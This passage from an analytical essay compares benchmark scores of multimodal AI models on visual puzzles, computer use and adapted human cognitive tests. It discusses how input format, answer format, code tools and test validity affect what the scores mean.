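| BabyVision | 28.9 | 64.7 | 65.7 | 12.6 |
| Scientific charts (CharXiv) | 78.4 | 85.8 | 83.7 | 66.0 |
| Photographs of everyday scenes (RealWorldQA) | 84.1 | 86.9 | 85.9 | 73.9 |
| Questions about robots' surroundings (ERQA) | 62.5 | 69.8 | 65.5 | 40.8 |
| Operating a computer (OSWorld-Verified) | 63.9 | 73.3 | 84.3 | 72.7 |

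The ranking on *BabyVision* is a fair guide to the ranking on the other three picture tests. Claude is last and Qwen3.6 third on all four. The size of the gains on *BabyVision* is a poorer guide. From Qwen3.6 to Qwen3.8, Alibaba's models gained 36.8 points on the *BabyVision* puzzles, but only 3.0 on photograph questions about robots' surroundings and 1.8 on those about everyday scenes. Limited room for improvement could explain the small gain on everyday scenes, but the robot questions left plenty of room.

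Computer use is even less connected to the puzzle scores. Operating a computer requires a model to find buttons and read menus in screenshots. Claude did this better than Qwen3.6 and about as well as Qwen3.7-Plus, which scored five times as high as Claude on *BabyVision*. Computer use also depends on planning and knowing the software, so Claude may have made up for weak vision in other ways. Even so, anyone who chose a model for office work by its puzzle scores would have ruled out a strong candidate.

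The evidence above is observational, and successive models differ in many respects. A direct test of a shared ability would train a model on one visual task and measure its performance on others before and after. It would also train a second copy for equally long on something else, since a model can improve just by getting used to the answer format. The training studies already described come closest to this test, and they give little support for a shared ability. Training a model to read Sokoban boards made it better at mazes but worse at a general picture test, and training GPT-4o on one digit search did not improve its performance on another with the same digits. Both studies used narrow training sets, so training on a broad mixture of puzzles might still carry over further.

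### The same model with other inputs and answer formats

It is also questionable to assume that a model solved its items by looking, or failed them by looking badly. In NeuroCognition's spatial working memory test, the player opens boxes one at a time to find a hidden token. After each find, the token moves to a box that hasn't held it yet. The score is the share of tokens found multiplied by the share of valid guesses that were free of avoidable errors, so 1 is perfect. The player identifies boxes by number in the text version and by column and row in the picture version. The table gives each model's average score over three games, and the average for 11 people who, like the models, could see their past moves.

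| Player | Easy, text | Easy, picture | Hard, text | Hard, picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.79 |
| GPT-5 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 1.00 | 0.63 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1.00 | 0.63 | 0.87 | 0.01 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 1.00 | 0.03 | 0.76 | 0.14 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 1.00 | 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.01 |

Using pictures barely changed people's scores but sharply lowered those of several models. Qwen3-VL-235B, the best of the ten models at Raven's matrices in pictures, scored close to zero here. But the low scores have little to do with working memory. In the easy picture version, Grok 4.1 Fast used all its 64 guesses, and on average 51 of them named a place where there was no box. It couldn't point to a box reliably, the same difficulty with rows and columns that GridProbe found in mazes. Haznitrama and colleagues classify these errors as "grounding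 failures" and separate them from failures of the ability they want to test, but the headline score combines both.

They conclude that models do worse with pictures because of the models' own limits, not because the picture versions are harder. The box search supports this, because people did equally well in both versions. Their other argument is that people score lower on Raven's matrices in text (43%) than in pictures (81%). This is weaker evidence, because the text items are different puzzles, with rules about, for example, the number of vowels in a string, and nine people took them.

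The form of the answer can matter as much as the form of the question. Wang and colleagues let some models answer with a picture, such as a scene shaded by distance, and for most tasks used fixed software rules to convert the picture into an answer. One model, SenseNova-Vision-7B-MoT, completed the whole benchmark both ways. It correctly identified which of two points was closer to the camera 33% of the time in text and 83% when it drew a depth map. On size comparisons, it scored 74% in text but 11% in drawings, mostly because the software couldn't extract an answer. The readable drawings work out at only five of 35, and four of those were right.

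A score of 33% on a question with two options is suspicious, since guessing gives about 50%. Three other models scored only 10% on the same depth questions, so they must have given unusable answers or mixed up "closer" and "farther". If they mixed up the words, they could see depth well, but the published score would still count against their vision.

GPT-5.4, the best text model, and GPT Image 2, the best drawing model, also solved partly different items. Of the 470 items, both solved 182, GPT-5.4 alone solved 96, and GPT Image 2 alone solved 71. Because these are different models, the answer format isn't the only possible cause. *BabyVision* raises a similar concern about answers in words and adds a version, BabyVision-Gen, in which the model draws its solution.

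### Scores with and without code

Many models can now write and run programs while working on a picture. A program can enlarge a corner, subtract one figure from another to find the odd one out, or search a maze pixel by pixel, as ChatGPT-5.2 apparently did when it had to draw a route. The score then depends on whether the model recognises that a problem suits a program, writes one that works and interprets the output correctly.

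On *BabyVision*, the code interpreter raised Qwen3.8-27B from 65.7% to 85.6%, which removed 58% of its errors. It raised Qwen3.7-Plus only from 64.7% to 70.4%, so the gap between the two models grew from 1 point to 15. A reader who saw only the scores with code would probably attribute that gap to a difference in visual ability.

Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 85.7% on *BabyVision* when it could use Python, according to NVIDIA, which hosts the model. Without tools or written reasoning, it failed on most of Hong and colleagues' tight spirals. The tasks differ too much for a direct comparison, but one result suggests that Kimi sees well and the other that it sees poorly. Tools help less on other kinds of test. On MMMU-Pro, which has university-level questions with pictures, they raised Kimi's score from 81.6% to 83.4%. A program can help a model find an answer that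 depends on how the pixels are arranged, but it is of little use when the subject matter is what makes the question hard.

Which score to use depends on the claim. Someone who will use the model with a code interpreter should look at the score with code. Someone who wants to know what the image encoder passes on to the language model needs the score without code, and preferably also the score without reasoning. Comparing one model's score with code to another's score without it is a mistake, and leaderboards that leave out the condition make this mistake more likely. The adults' 94.1% doesn't settle which score to use, since they solved the items by looking and nobody tested how they would do with a computer.

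### Human tests as measures or as probes

Researchers who give human tests to models disagree, mostly implicitly, about how much the tests' history matters. In a 1983 paper that Sinha and colleagues cite, the psychometrician Susan Embretson distinguished two kinds of evidence for a test. One concerns the steps a person must carry out to solve its items, and the other concerns how its scores relate to other measures, such as school results or a diagnosis. Line orientation tests have both kinds of evidence in people, but neither automatically applies to a model, which may solve the items by other steps and has no diagnosis to be compared with, as the clinical norms for Benton's test showed.

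On the strict view, therefore, a human test has no established meaning for models until someone has validated it on models. In *Mind's Eye*, for example, Sinha and colleagues justify using computer-drawn puzzles by saying that performance on them correlates with real-world abilities. They cite three studies, two about people and one about a program built to solve Raven's matrices. The human studies are relevant to what the puzzles measure in people, but the claim still needs to be tested on multimodal models.

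These tests can be defended as useful even if they don't measure intelligence. *Mind's Eye* has 800 items, and its generator controls how far a shape turns or how often a sheet of paper folds, while colour and layout vary independently. Wrong options correspond to particular mistakes, such as choosing a mirror image instead of a rotation. If a model keeps choosing mirror images, that finding holds even if there is no general ability called mental rotation. Sinha and colleagues say they treat the answers as "behavioral signatures under controlled stimuli" and warn that results on synthetic pictures may not carry over to natural ones.

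That position is sound, but the paper doesn't keep to it. People averaged about 80% and did worse on harder items, while the models' accuracy was flat across difficulty levels. Sinha and colleagues conclude that the models lack basic visual operations altogether. However, GPT-4o averaged 28% over the eight tasks, OpenAI's o3 24% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 33%, where chance was 23%. A model that guesses will score about the same at every difficulty level, whatever the reason it guesses, and it may guess because it can't make out the picture. Their analysis of a model's internal attention doesn't rule this out. The model gave more weight to the correct option than to the others when it answered correctly, but weighted them all about equally when it answered wrongly. This is little evidence that it had found the right place and then reasoned badly. All three models date from 2025 or earlier, so the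 scores don't show how well current models would do.

Haznitrama and colleagues defend each adaptation separately. Models see the full history of their moves, so they don't need to remember them, but the researchers argue that the box search still requires the player to update its understanding of the situation and act on it. For Raven's matrices, they argue that the text and picture versions measure the same thing because fluid intelligence is, by definition, independent of the form of presentation. But a definition can't establish that two tests measure the same thing. GPT-5 scored 54% on the text items and 28% on the pictures, so at least one of the versions is also measuring something else.

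Their treatment of the box search is more convincing because they tested people with and without the history. People averaged 0.90 without it and 0.98 with it, and the participants blamed their mistakes on forgetting which boxes they had opened. This confirms that the history removes the need to remember. It also undermines the appeal to the test's clinical record. Psychiatrists use the test to detect people at risk of psychosis, and researchers have found deficits on it in people with autism, but those results come from the version that requires memory. Healthy people make almost no errors in the version that models take, and nobody knows whether patients would do worse.

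The same study tried to supply the missing evidence by correlating each test with another benchmark that should require the same ability. The box search correlated at 0.43 with a task that asks questions about a long passage delivered one word at a time. A card-sorting test of flexibility correlated at 0.24 with a benchmark on switching between tasks. With ten models, neither correlation is distinguishable from zero. The study attributes the weak correlations to differences in how demanding the tests are, which may be true, but the same explanation could be given for almost any result.

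The strongest correlation, 0.87, was between Raven's matrices in pictures and ARC-AGI-2, a set of coloured-grid puzzles, but it rests on only six models. One of them, Gemini 3 Pro, scored three times as high on ARC-AGI-2 as the next best. Without it, the correlation drops to 0.65, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero with five models. Confirming a true correlation of 0.43 with reasonable certainty would take about 40 models. Factor analysis would take more, but 156 models already have scores on the text benchmarks, and running a few hundred line, search and maze items on each would take little work by comparison. It would be harder to obtain scores for the same models, under the same conditions, on useful visual jobs such as checking a wiring plan or reading a scan.
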